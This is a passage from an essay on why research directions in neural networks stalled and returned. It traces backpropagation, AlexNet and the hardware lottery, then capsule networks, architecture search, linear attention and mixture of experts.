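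Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, came closest to ending the stall early. His 1974 thesis describes an efficient way to calculate how each part of a complicated system affects its final error, a calculation needed to train a multilayer network. He applied the method to political forecasting and mentioned neural networks only briefly. Werbos recalls that his committee had doubts about the early versions and that Minsky, whom he visited around 1971, wasn't interested. Minsky also remembered Werbos having the idea, and said he had thought it impractical because it learned slowly and could get stuck on a poor solution.

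### Backpropagation and the first revival

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their version of this method, backpropagation, in 1986. They replaced the perceptron's sudden threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that every small change in a weight had a measurable effect. A sudden threshold is flat on either side of the jump, so a small change usually has no effect and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

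The network first computes its output as usual. It then works backward, assigning each unit a share of the error, δ:

output unit: δ = o(1 − o) × (t − o)

hidden unit: δ = o(1 − o) × (the sum of w × δ over the units it feeds)

Here o is the unit's output, t is the correct answer, and each w is the weight on a connection to a later unit. The factor o(1 − o) is the slope of the curve. Each weight then changes in proportion to the δ of the unit it feeds times the signal it carries. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, however many weights there are.

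The examples in the 1986 work were tiny. Papert pointed out that one network needed 2,232 training steps to learn exclusive-or. That network had only seven adjustable numbers, including thresholds, so the 6ND rule gives about 94,000 operations for its training, which a large computer of the 1960s could have done in seconds. Papert argued that researchers could easily have run the new experiments in 1970.

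A more impressive network, NETtalk, learned to pronounce English text. It was 95% accurate on the 1,024 words it trained on and 78% accurate on new text from the same speaker. Training took about 12 hours on a VAX, a common minicomputer. The fastest computers of the mid-1960s could do arithmetic about as fast, though few researchers could have had one to themselves for 12 hours.

The compute-driven account therefore doesn't explain the first revival very well. Cheap computers surely made experiments easier, but the field had mainly lacked a training method. With more researchers, it could plausibly have found one sooner, perhaps by ten years. Werbos had most of the method in 1974, and at least two other people, David Parker and Yann LeCun, independently found similar ones around 1985. Still, Rosenblatt and Widrow had both looked for such a method and failed. Rosenblatt had proposed sending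 errors backward through the network, and used the term "back-propagating", but he kept the sudden threshold.

An earlier revival of neural networks might have had little practical value. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that useful neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon 20 years earlier. This doesn't rule out an earlier discovery of backpropagation, since discovering it required only toy networks.

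Researchers returned quickly once the method was known. By one count that Olazaran cites, the community grew from 200 to 1,200 people between 1986 and 1988. Funders were more careful. A study for the Defense Department's research agency suggested spending $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million for 28 months.

### The second decline

Interest in neural networks fell again from the mid-1990s, partly because support vector machines were easier to train and often at least as accurate on the small datasets of the time. A support vector machine, which Cortes and Vapnik introduced in its standard form in 1995, separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Finding this boundary is a problem with a single best solution, so training can't get stuck at a worse one, as it can in a neural network.

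Deep networks also had a technical problem that follows from the formulas for δ. The error signal is multiplied at each layer by the slope o(1 − o), which is never more than 1/4. After ten layers, these factors shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its original size unless large weights compensate, so the early layers barely learn. Sepp Hochreiter analyzed this "vanishing gradient" problem in 1991.

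The second stall was less complete than the first. According to Communications of the ACM, a 1996 textbook still treated neural networks as one of the three main approaches to AI. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues reported that a system built on their networks was reading several million bank checks a day. But most researchers remained unconvinced that networks would work on harder images.

Researchers who kept working on neural networks remember having trouble publishing. By their account, the organizers of the NeurIPS conference turned down a workshop on deep learning in 2007, and the group held its own meeting nearby. In early 2012 LeCun withdrew a paper from the computer-vision conference CVPR and complained in writing that the reviewers were uninformed or biased. Leading conferences reject most papers, so we can't tell from a few cases how much prejudice there was.

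In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small program that was led by Geoffrey Hinton and included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Two years later, Hinton and colleagues showed how to train a deep network one layer at a time before applying backpropagation. Their result brought new attention to the field, though the technique soon turned out to be unnecessary for many tasks. The program may have mattered more than the technique because it kept experienced researchers working together and training students.

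### Graphics chips, ImageNet and AlexNet

Video games had meanwhile created a market for graphics chips, which do many simple calculations in parallel. NVIDIA made its chips much easier to program for other purposes in 2007, and in 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng used one to train some networks up to 70 times faster than on an ordinary processor. In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues set a record for reading handwritten digits with plain backpropagation, a large network, artificially distorted training images and graphics chips. An old method had succeeded with much more compute and few new ideas, which is close to what the compute-driven account predicts.

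AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, ended the second stall in 2012. In the ImageNet contest, the right category was not among its top five guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took five to six days on two graphics chips.

AlexNet also needed better methods. Its units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The slope is therefore 1 whenever a unit is active, and the error signal shrinks much less than it does in units with an S-shaped curve. In a small test, switching from S-shaped units made training about six times faster. Fukushima had used units like AlexNet's in 1969, but few people had tried them in deep networks trained with backpropagation.

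The by-product account fits this mixture fairly well, because the researchers wanted accuracy and the savings in hardware came from an industry with other aims. The goal-directed account explains less of it, though AlexNet's designers had a good reason to choose units that learned quickly, since a training run took almost a week.

More researchers in the 1990s might have found these methods sooner, but the compute would still have been a serious obstacle. AlexNet took roughly 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network in Hernandez and Brown's study, reached the same accuracy with 44 times fewer. At rough speeds for each date, and ignoring limits on memory, training would have taken:

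| Hardware | Operations per second | AlexNet | EfficientNet-b0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest computer of 1969 | 10⁷ | 800 years | 19 years |
| Fast workstation, mid-1990s | 10⁸ | 80 years | 2 years |
| Fastest supercomputer of 1995 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 18 days | 10 hours |
| Two graphics chips, 2012 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 6 days | 3 hours |

The methods of 2019 would have made a network like AlexNet practical by 1995 for a group with a few dozen workstations, but not in 1969. Researchers in the 1990s would have had to discover those methods without cheap compute for experiments. They also had no dataset like ImageNet, so somebody would have had to collect and label a million photographs for a method that most of the field had given up on. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released ImageNet in 2009, after paying people online to label photographs from the web. Programmable graphics chips had been available since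 2007, so a larger community could probably have built such a network two or three years before AlexNet.

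## Directions within deep learning that stalled, and some that returned

### The hardware lottery

Neural networks revived when researchers began running them on graphics chips designed for video games. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, considers this perhaps the clearest case of a wider pattern, in which a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if a rival idea is better. Ideas that don't suit the available tools look like failures.

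Ordinary processors are slow at multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. Hooker cites a Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognize cats in 2012. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Software can also hold back neural network research. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, languages that suited symbolic AI but made neural networks cumbersome to program.

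Hooker expected the problem to get worse as chips became more specialized. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies design for methods they expect to last. An idea that needs an unusual operation then falls further behind.

One objection to the hardware lottery argument, which Hooker concedes, is that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on whatever already runs well. Researchers can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before they are common, which helps create a market for those chips.

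A method's fit with the hardware is only partly luck. Fetching a number from a chip's external memory takes more than a hundred times as much energy as multiplying two numbers, so almost any affordable chip will run methods more efficiently if they reuse the data they fetch, as matrix multiplication does.

Comparing an idea with its rivals per FLOP as well as per second is a rough test for a hardware lottery. Pruned networks often do well per FLOP but badly per second, so hardware plausibly held them back. If an idea also does worse per FLOP, a different chip probably wouldn't have made it competitive.

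### Capsule networks

Most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. They recognize an object well when it moves sideways, but need many more examples to recognize it at a new angle. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, tried to fix this with capsules, which are groups of units whose combined output is a vector, or list of numbers. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and angle.

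The network then has to work out which parts belong to which object. It does this by routing:

1. Each lower capsule multiplies its vector by learned matrices to predict the vector of every higher capsule. For instance, the angle of a roof predicts the angle of the house.
2. Each lower capsule divides its output among the higher capsules, equally at first.
3. Each higher capsule adds up the predictions, weighted by those shares. It then shrinks the total, s, to a length below 1 using v = |s|²/(1 + |s|²) × s/|s|.
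4. The network measures how well each prediction agrees with v, by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. It adds this to a running score, and sets the new shares in proportion to e raised to the score.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, usually for three rounds in total.

Suppose a roof capsule and a wall capsule both predict (2, 0) for "house", but for "boat" the roof capsule predicts (0, 2) and the wall capsule predicts (0, −2). The house predictions add up to a vector that shrinks to length 0.8, while the boat predictions cancel. The share of each part's output that goes to "house" rises from 50% in the first round to 83% in the second and 97% in the third.

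On handwritten digits, the capsule network had an error rate of 0.25%, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with four times as many parameters. That is a difference of 14 images in a test set of 10,000, and using three rounds of routing instead of one accounted for only four of them. Harder versions of the task gave better evidence. The capsule network misclassified 5.2% of overlapping digits, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network, and correctly classified 79% of slightly distorted digits, compared with 66%.

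The capsule system did poorly on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, it had an error rate of 10.6%, even after combining seven networks. Sabour and colleagues noted that convolutional networks had about the same error rate when researchers first tried them on the task. They expected capsules to need many more small insights before they could beat a mature technology.

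Media reports were less cautious and called capsules "potentially revolutionary", as Noor recalls in *Are Capsule Networks Still Relevant or Headed for the Trash?* (2025). Many researchers tried to improve capsules but ran into practical problems. In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019), Barham and Isard reported from their own experience that capsules ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on graphics chips and other accelerators.

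Accelerator software relies on a small set of hand-tuned routines for common operations, and capsules needed operations outside that set. Tools for generating new routines were unreliable. In a test on an ordinary convolution, an hour's search produced code eight times too slow. The best workaround for capsules was to rearrange the data to fit existing routines, which meant copying and moving about a hundred times more data than necessary. Barham and Isard complain in their paper that engineers keep improving performance on five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore.

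Hooker uses this as an example of a lost hardware lottery, but the software could also be improved. *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (Nair and Jiang, 2018), a student project at Princeton, made training 2.2 times faster with automatically generated routines.

A good rival explanation is that capsules didn't work as intended. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, trained 121 capsule designs on small images and examined the routing. A roof capsule should send its output to a "house" capsule in one picture and a "church" capsule in another. But in the middle layers of a typical network, each capsule effectively sent its output to fewer than two of the 16 capsules above it across all images. More than half of the capsules in the later hidden layers no longer responded to anything. Mitterreiter and colleagues attribute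 this to a vanishing gradient, which also held back deep networks in the 1990s.

Other tests gave similar results. Mitterreiter and colleagues cite one study in which adding layers didn't improve accuracy and another in which removing the routing made networks more robust to distortion. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) found that changing the routing algorithm mostly left the classifications the same. The best capsule variant reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly below AlexNet's, when the best non-capsule designs were above 90%.

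Many of these failures appeared in small networks, where speed wasn't the main obstacle. With better hardware, researchers would probably have found the failures sooner, but they might also have tried more variants, so slow hardware can't be ruled out as a cause.

Meanwhile, convolutional networks became good enough at what capsules were meant to do better. Air Street Press' *who remembers capsule networks*, an investor's blog post, points out that training convolutional networks on altered copies of images and on larger datasets could reduce many of their weaknesses. In 2021 Hinton proposed a successor to capsules called GLOM, which Communications of the ACM describes as an idea about representation, not a working system. A few groups still work on capsules. *FastCaps* (2025), for example, prunes them and simplifies the routing so they can run on reprogrammable chips.

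### Neural architecture search

Capsules came from a researcher's intuition about vision. Another approach was to have a computer design the network. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one network, the controller, to write descriptions of others. They trained each proposed network and used its accuracy as a reward to improve the controller's proposals. The best design had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, 0.09 percentage points lower than the previous best network of a similar kind, and was 5% faster.

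The search took a huge amount of computation for such a small gain. It used 800 graphics chips for three to four weeks according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey, or for two weeks according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a later survey of 1,000 papers. That is 11,200 to 22,400 chip-days. According to *Transformer-Guided Swarm Intelligence for Frugal Neural Architecture Search* (2026), computing demands like these confined the research to rich industrial laboratories.

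Researchers quickly reduced the compute that the search needed. Google's second version, which designed a small building block and repeated it to make a full network, took 32,400 to 43,200 chip-hours. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* that most of the compute went into training candidate networks whose parameters were immediately thrown away. Their method, ENAS, treats every candidate as part of one large network, so all the candidates share parameters and none needs training from scratch during the search. With 12 layers, six possible operations in each layer and any combination of shortcuts between layers, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁹ candidates.

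ENAS finished in under 16 hours on one chip. Pham and colleagues claimed that it reduced the computation needed for the search more than 1,000-fold, and their figures imply at least 2,000-fold if the chips were equally fast. The resulting network had an error rate of 2.89%, slightly worse than the 2.65% from the more compute-intensive search. The reduction mattered only if the search found something worth having, which limits how far the result supports the goal-directed account, although few results in machine learning look like better support.

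Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested this by choosing networks at random and, to save compute, stopping the bad ones early. For example, a search might start with 256 random networks and keep only the best quarter after 1, 4, 16 and 64 epochs, leaving one network to train for the full 256. This takes 1,024 epochs in total, whereas training all 256 networks fully would take 65,536.

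Random search with early stopping had an error rate of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than ENAS's published 2.89%. On the Penn Treebank the two were nearly tied, with perplexities of 56.4 and 56.3. DARTS, a newer search method, did better, but random search with shared parameters roughly matched it on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar also reviewed 12 recent architecture search papers from leading conferences and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

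Google's own comparison had been more favorable to the controller. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) reports that, with equal compute, the controller's best network was over one percentage point more accurate than the best from random search. Those networks were trained for only 20 epochs and came from a different set of candidates. Clever searching can therefore help, though much of the benefit evidently came from people choosing a set of candidates in which even a random network was good.

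Interest in architecture search peaked around 2018, according to the blog post *Rethink the Future of AutoML*. The method produced useful networks, including MobileNet-V3 and the EfficientNets. The post attributes the decline to Vision Transformers, which repeat one simple layer and leave little to search for. *Universal Neural Architecture Space* (2025) similarly argues that attention layers require so much computation that searches including them often decide only whether to use one.

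*DNA Family* (2024), a paper by researchers still working on architecture search, attributes more of the field's stall to bad rankings. Sharing parameters among candidates cut the compute needed for the search by a factor of a thousand, but the candidate that looks best during the search often isn't the best after full training. The paper also mentions the compute required and the ease of adapting existing designs. The ranking problem is real, though the paper's emphasis on it isn't surprising, since it proposes a solution.

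Architecture search has since returned in a modest form, with language models proposing the designs. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model suggests a starting network and some alternatives for each part, and a conventional search chooses among them. On a fluid-flow problem, the search improved only one of three starting networks. For one of the other two, the alternatives were too similar for the choice to matter, so the search still depends on being given good candidates.

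### Recurrent networks and linear attention

Until 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs. A recurrent network reads a passage one token at a time and updates a fixed-size summary after each. Each update depends on the previous one, so training on a 1,000-token passage takes 1,000 steps in sequence, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle. A Transformer can process all 1,000 tokens at once in each layer.

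Recurrent networks also suffer from vanishing gradients, because the error signal has to travel back through every token. LSTMs, which date from 1997, reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Air Street Press argues that the Transformer succeeded where capsule networks failed because it solved a problem that more compute and data couldn't solve.

The Transformer suited the hardware better than the LSTM did, and in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues it also performed better per FLOP. Part of that second advantage could still be due to the hardware, if researchers stopped improving LSTMs because they were slow to train.

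Attention has its own drawback. A text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, so doubling its length quadruples the work. How much this matters depends on the model's width, d, which is how many numbers represent each token. A standard Transformer layer has about 12d² parameters and uses each in one multiplication per token. The comparisons, and the averaging that follows them, add about nd multiplications per token. The ratio of the two is

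nd / 12d² = n / 12d

GPT-3 had a width of 12,288 and read at most 2,048 tokens. At that length, comparing and combining tokens in attention took about 1.4% as much arithmetic as the rest of the model, so even eliminating this step would have saved almost no arithmetic. This helps explain why developers ignored dozens of attention methods designed to reduce arithmetic around 2020. Dao and colleagues identified another reason, which is that these methods neglected memory traffic. In a model with a width of 4,096 that reads 100,000 tokens, the same step takes about twice as much arithmetic as everything else.

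Linear attention avoids the growing cost by going back to a fixed-size summary. In ordinary attention, the current token has a query, q, and the model compares it with the key, k, of every earlier token to decide how much of each value, v, to use. Without the exponential function and scaling that ordinary attention applies to these comparisons, the result is

output = (q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q = Sq

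S is a table of numbers. For each new token, the model adds vkᵀ to the table and can then discard that token's key and value. In the earlier example of a layer with 100 heads, where each key and each value has 100 numbers, ordinary attention stores 20,000 numbers per token, or 2 billion for a text of 100,000 tokens. Linear attention stores 100 tables of 10,000 numbers, or 1 million in total, however long the text is.

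The drawback is limited memory. A 100-by-100 table can store at most 100 unrelated key-value pairs without mixing them up. A model that relies on such tables may retain the gist of a long document but lose a phone number in the middle of it.

Ordinary attention was also becoming more efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, made longer texts practical by having all the heads share one set of keys and values. In the paper's example, a model would store 200 numbers per token instead of 20,000. Sharing made models somewhat worse, but later methods, including DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, recovered most of the lost quality.

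Recurrent networks returned after researchers found a way to train them in parallel. State-space models, a newer kind of recurrent network, update their summary h by a rule of the form

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

where x is the input and a and b control how much to keep and how much to add. Two such steps combine into one step of the same form:

h₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

A chip can combine neighboring steps in pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on, processing 1,000 tokens in as few as 10 rounds. An LSTM's steps can't be combined this way because each one passes the summary through curved functions. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, made a and b depend on the current token so that the model could retain some information and discard the rest. Gu and Dao also adapted the idea to existing hardware by keeping the summary in the chip's fast memory, as Dao had done with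 the table of scores in FlashAttention.

Newer versions of linear attention are also better at replacing values in memory. If the memory returns 5 for some key and the model then stores 7 under the same key, basic linear attention returns 12. DeltaNet first subtracts the value the memory already returns, so the result is 7. It is named after the delta rule, a learning rule that Widrow's group developed around 1960, before giving up on multilayer networks.

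The most successful designs are hybrids, which keep a few ordinary attention layers for exact recall. In 2024 NVIDIA researchers compared models with 8 billion parameters trained on the same data. A pure Mamba model had trouble with tasks such as looking up a number in a phone book. A hybrid in which only 7% of the layers used attention beat an ordinary Transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. Several large models have since used such layers:

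| Model | Date | Total parameters | Fixed-state layers per attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 456 billion | 7 |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 80 billion | 3 |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 48 billion | 3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | About 30 billion | About 4 |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 397 billion | 3 |

MiniMax, a Chinese company, went back to ordinary attention in every layer for its M2 model in October 2025. It said its hybrid of linear and ordinary attention had done as well as ordinary attention on the usual benchmarks, but was worse at multi-step reasoning at larger scale. The software for the hybrid was also less mature. In the same month, Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear did better than a model that used only ordinary attention and was trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Both findings could be right, because the two companies used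 different kinds of linear attention and different tests.

The timing fits the goal-directed account. More efficient attention helped little when context windows were 2,048 tokens, and developers adopted it once agents and long documents had made attention a major part of the compute.

### Mixture of experts

Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton introduced mixture of experts in 1991 to keep different parts of a task from interfering with each other during learning, rather than to save compute. They divided the task among several small networks, the experts, and another network set the weight given to each. On a vowel recognition test, the mixture needed about half as many passes through the data as a single network. But every expert processed every example, so a larger mixture still took more compute to run.

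In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google ran only a few experts for each token. This separates a model's total parameters, which determine how much it can store, from its active parameters, which determine how much arithmetic it does. Suppose a model has 2 billion parameters that every token uses and eight experts with 1 billion each. For each token, the model does the following:

1. A small router gives each expert a score. Say experts 3 and 5 score highest, with 2.0 and 1.0.
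2. The router turns those two scores into weights in proportion to e^2.0 and e^1.0, or 73% and 27%.
3. Only experts 3 and 5 process the token, and the model adds their outputs using those weights.

The model has 10 billion parameters in total but uses only 4 billion on each token, so it does about as much arithmetic as an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model. It still needs enough memory for all 10 billion. (Real models have a separate set of experts and a router in each of many layers, but the accounting is the same.)

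In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues built models with up to 137 billion parameters, an enormous number at the time. They put the experts between LSTM layers, which the Transformer was about to replace. Google continued the work with Transformers and reported in 2021 that its Switch Transformer trained up to seven times faster than an ordinary model with the same resources. Most other developers still built ordinary models, which the Switch Transformer's designers blamed on complexity, communication overhead and unstable training.

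These obstacles are mostly engineering problems. Graphics chips are efficient when they process many tokens with the same parameters, but routing divides the tokens among experts with different parameters. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts in a layer, so a batch of 1,000 tokens gives each expert only about 31 on average. Developers therefore need very large batches to keep the chips busy. The experts are also spread across different chips, so tokens have to move between them, and the other chips have to wait for the one with the most work.

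The router can make the imbalance worse. An expert that gets slightly more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it more, and eventually a few experts process nearly all the tokens. Early systems added a penalty for uneven use, which kept all the experts in use but could make the router send tokens to the wrong ones. DeepSeek's adjustable bias was one way to reduce this conflict between balancing the load and choosing the right expert.

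Mixture of experts spread after the French company Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023, with 47 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. Meta still chose an ordinary design for Llama 3 in 2024, saying that it wanted stable training, but used experts in Llama 4 a year later. By then most of the largest open models had them:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
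|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral (2023) | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 117 billion | 5 billion | 4.4% |

Estimates of the saving in training compute range from 2× to 20×. The saving on inference is easier to see, but it mainly benefits companies with many users. They can spread the parameters over many chips and collect enough tokens to keep every expert busy, whereas someone running the model at home needs memory for experts that are idle most of the time.

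By the rough test above, mixture of experts had been losing a hardware lottery, because it was better per FLOP but that advantage was hard to turn into a saving in time. Engineers solved most of the problem with better software on the same kind of chip. They had much more reason to do so once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on models.

### Why some directions returned

The four cases stalled for different reasons:

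| Direction | Why most researchers left or stayed away | What changed | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | Poor accuracy on photographs, slow on accelerators | Ordinary networks improved | A small niche |
| Neural architecture search | Little advantage over random search, unreliable rankings, uniform Transformer designs | Language models could propose candidates | Active on a small scale |
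| Recurrent networks and linear attention | Slow training, weak recall, little to save on short texts | Parallel training, hybrid designs, much longer texts | In several large models |
| Mixture of experts | Uneven workloads, communication costs, unstable training | Better software, larger models, many more users | Standard in large open models |

Hardware was a serious obstacle in three cases, but it can't explain why two of those directions returned and capsules didn't. The two that returned greatly reduced computing needs that were growing. Larger compute budgets helped create those needs, so the compute-driven and goal-directed accounts both explain part of the revival. Architecture search shows that reducing the compute a method needs isn't enough when the method offers little benefit.

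These lessons come from a biased sample, because people remember ideas that returned and forget most of those that didn't. Suppose researchers abandoned 400 directions that suited the hardware badly, and 10 of them later succeeded. The chance of returning would be 2.5%, but someone who studied only the 10 successes would find a hardware problem every time and might conclude that ideas with a hardware problem are likely to return.

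The failures in this section are all famous. Hinton backed capsules, and Google funded architecture search. Air Street Press adds federated learning, which trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place, and chips that imitate the brain, which have absorbed billions of dollars with little practical result so far. Thousands of less prominent ideas ended after one or two papers, and nobody knows how many were worth continuing. A fairer study would follow every method presented at a conference in, say, 2017 to the present, including those that nobody has cited since.
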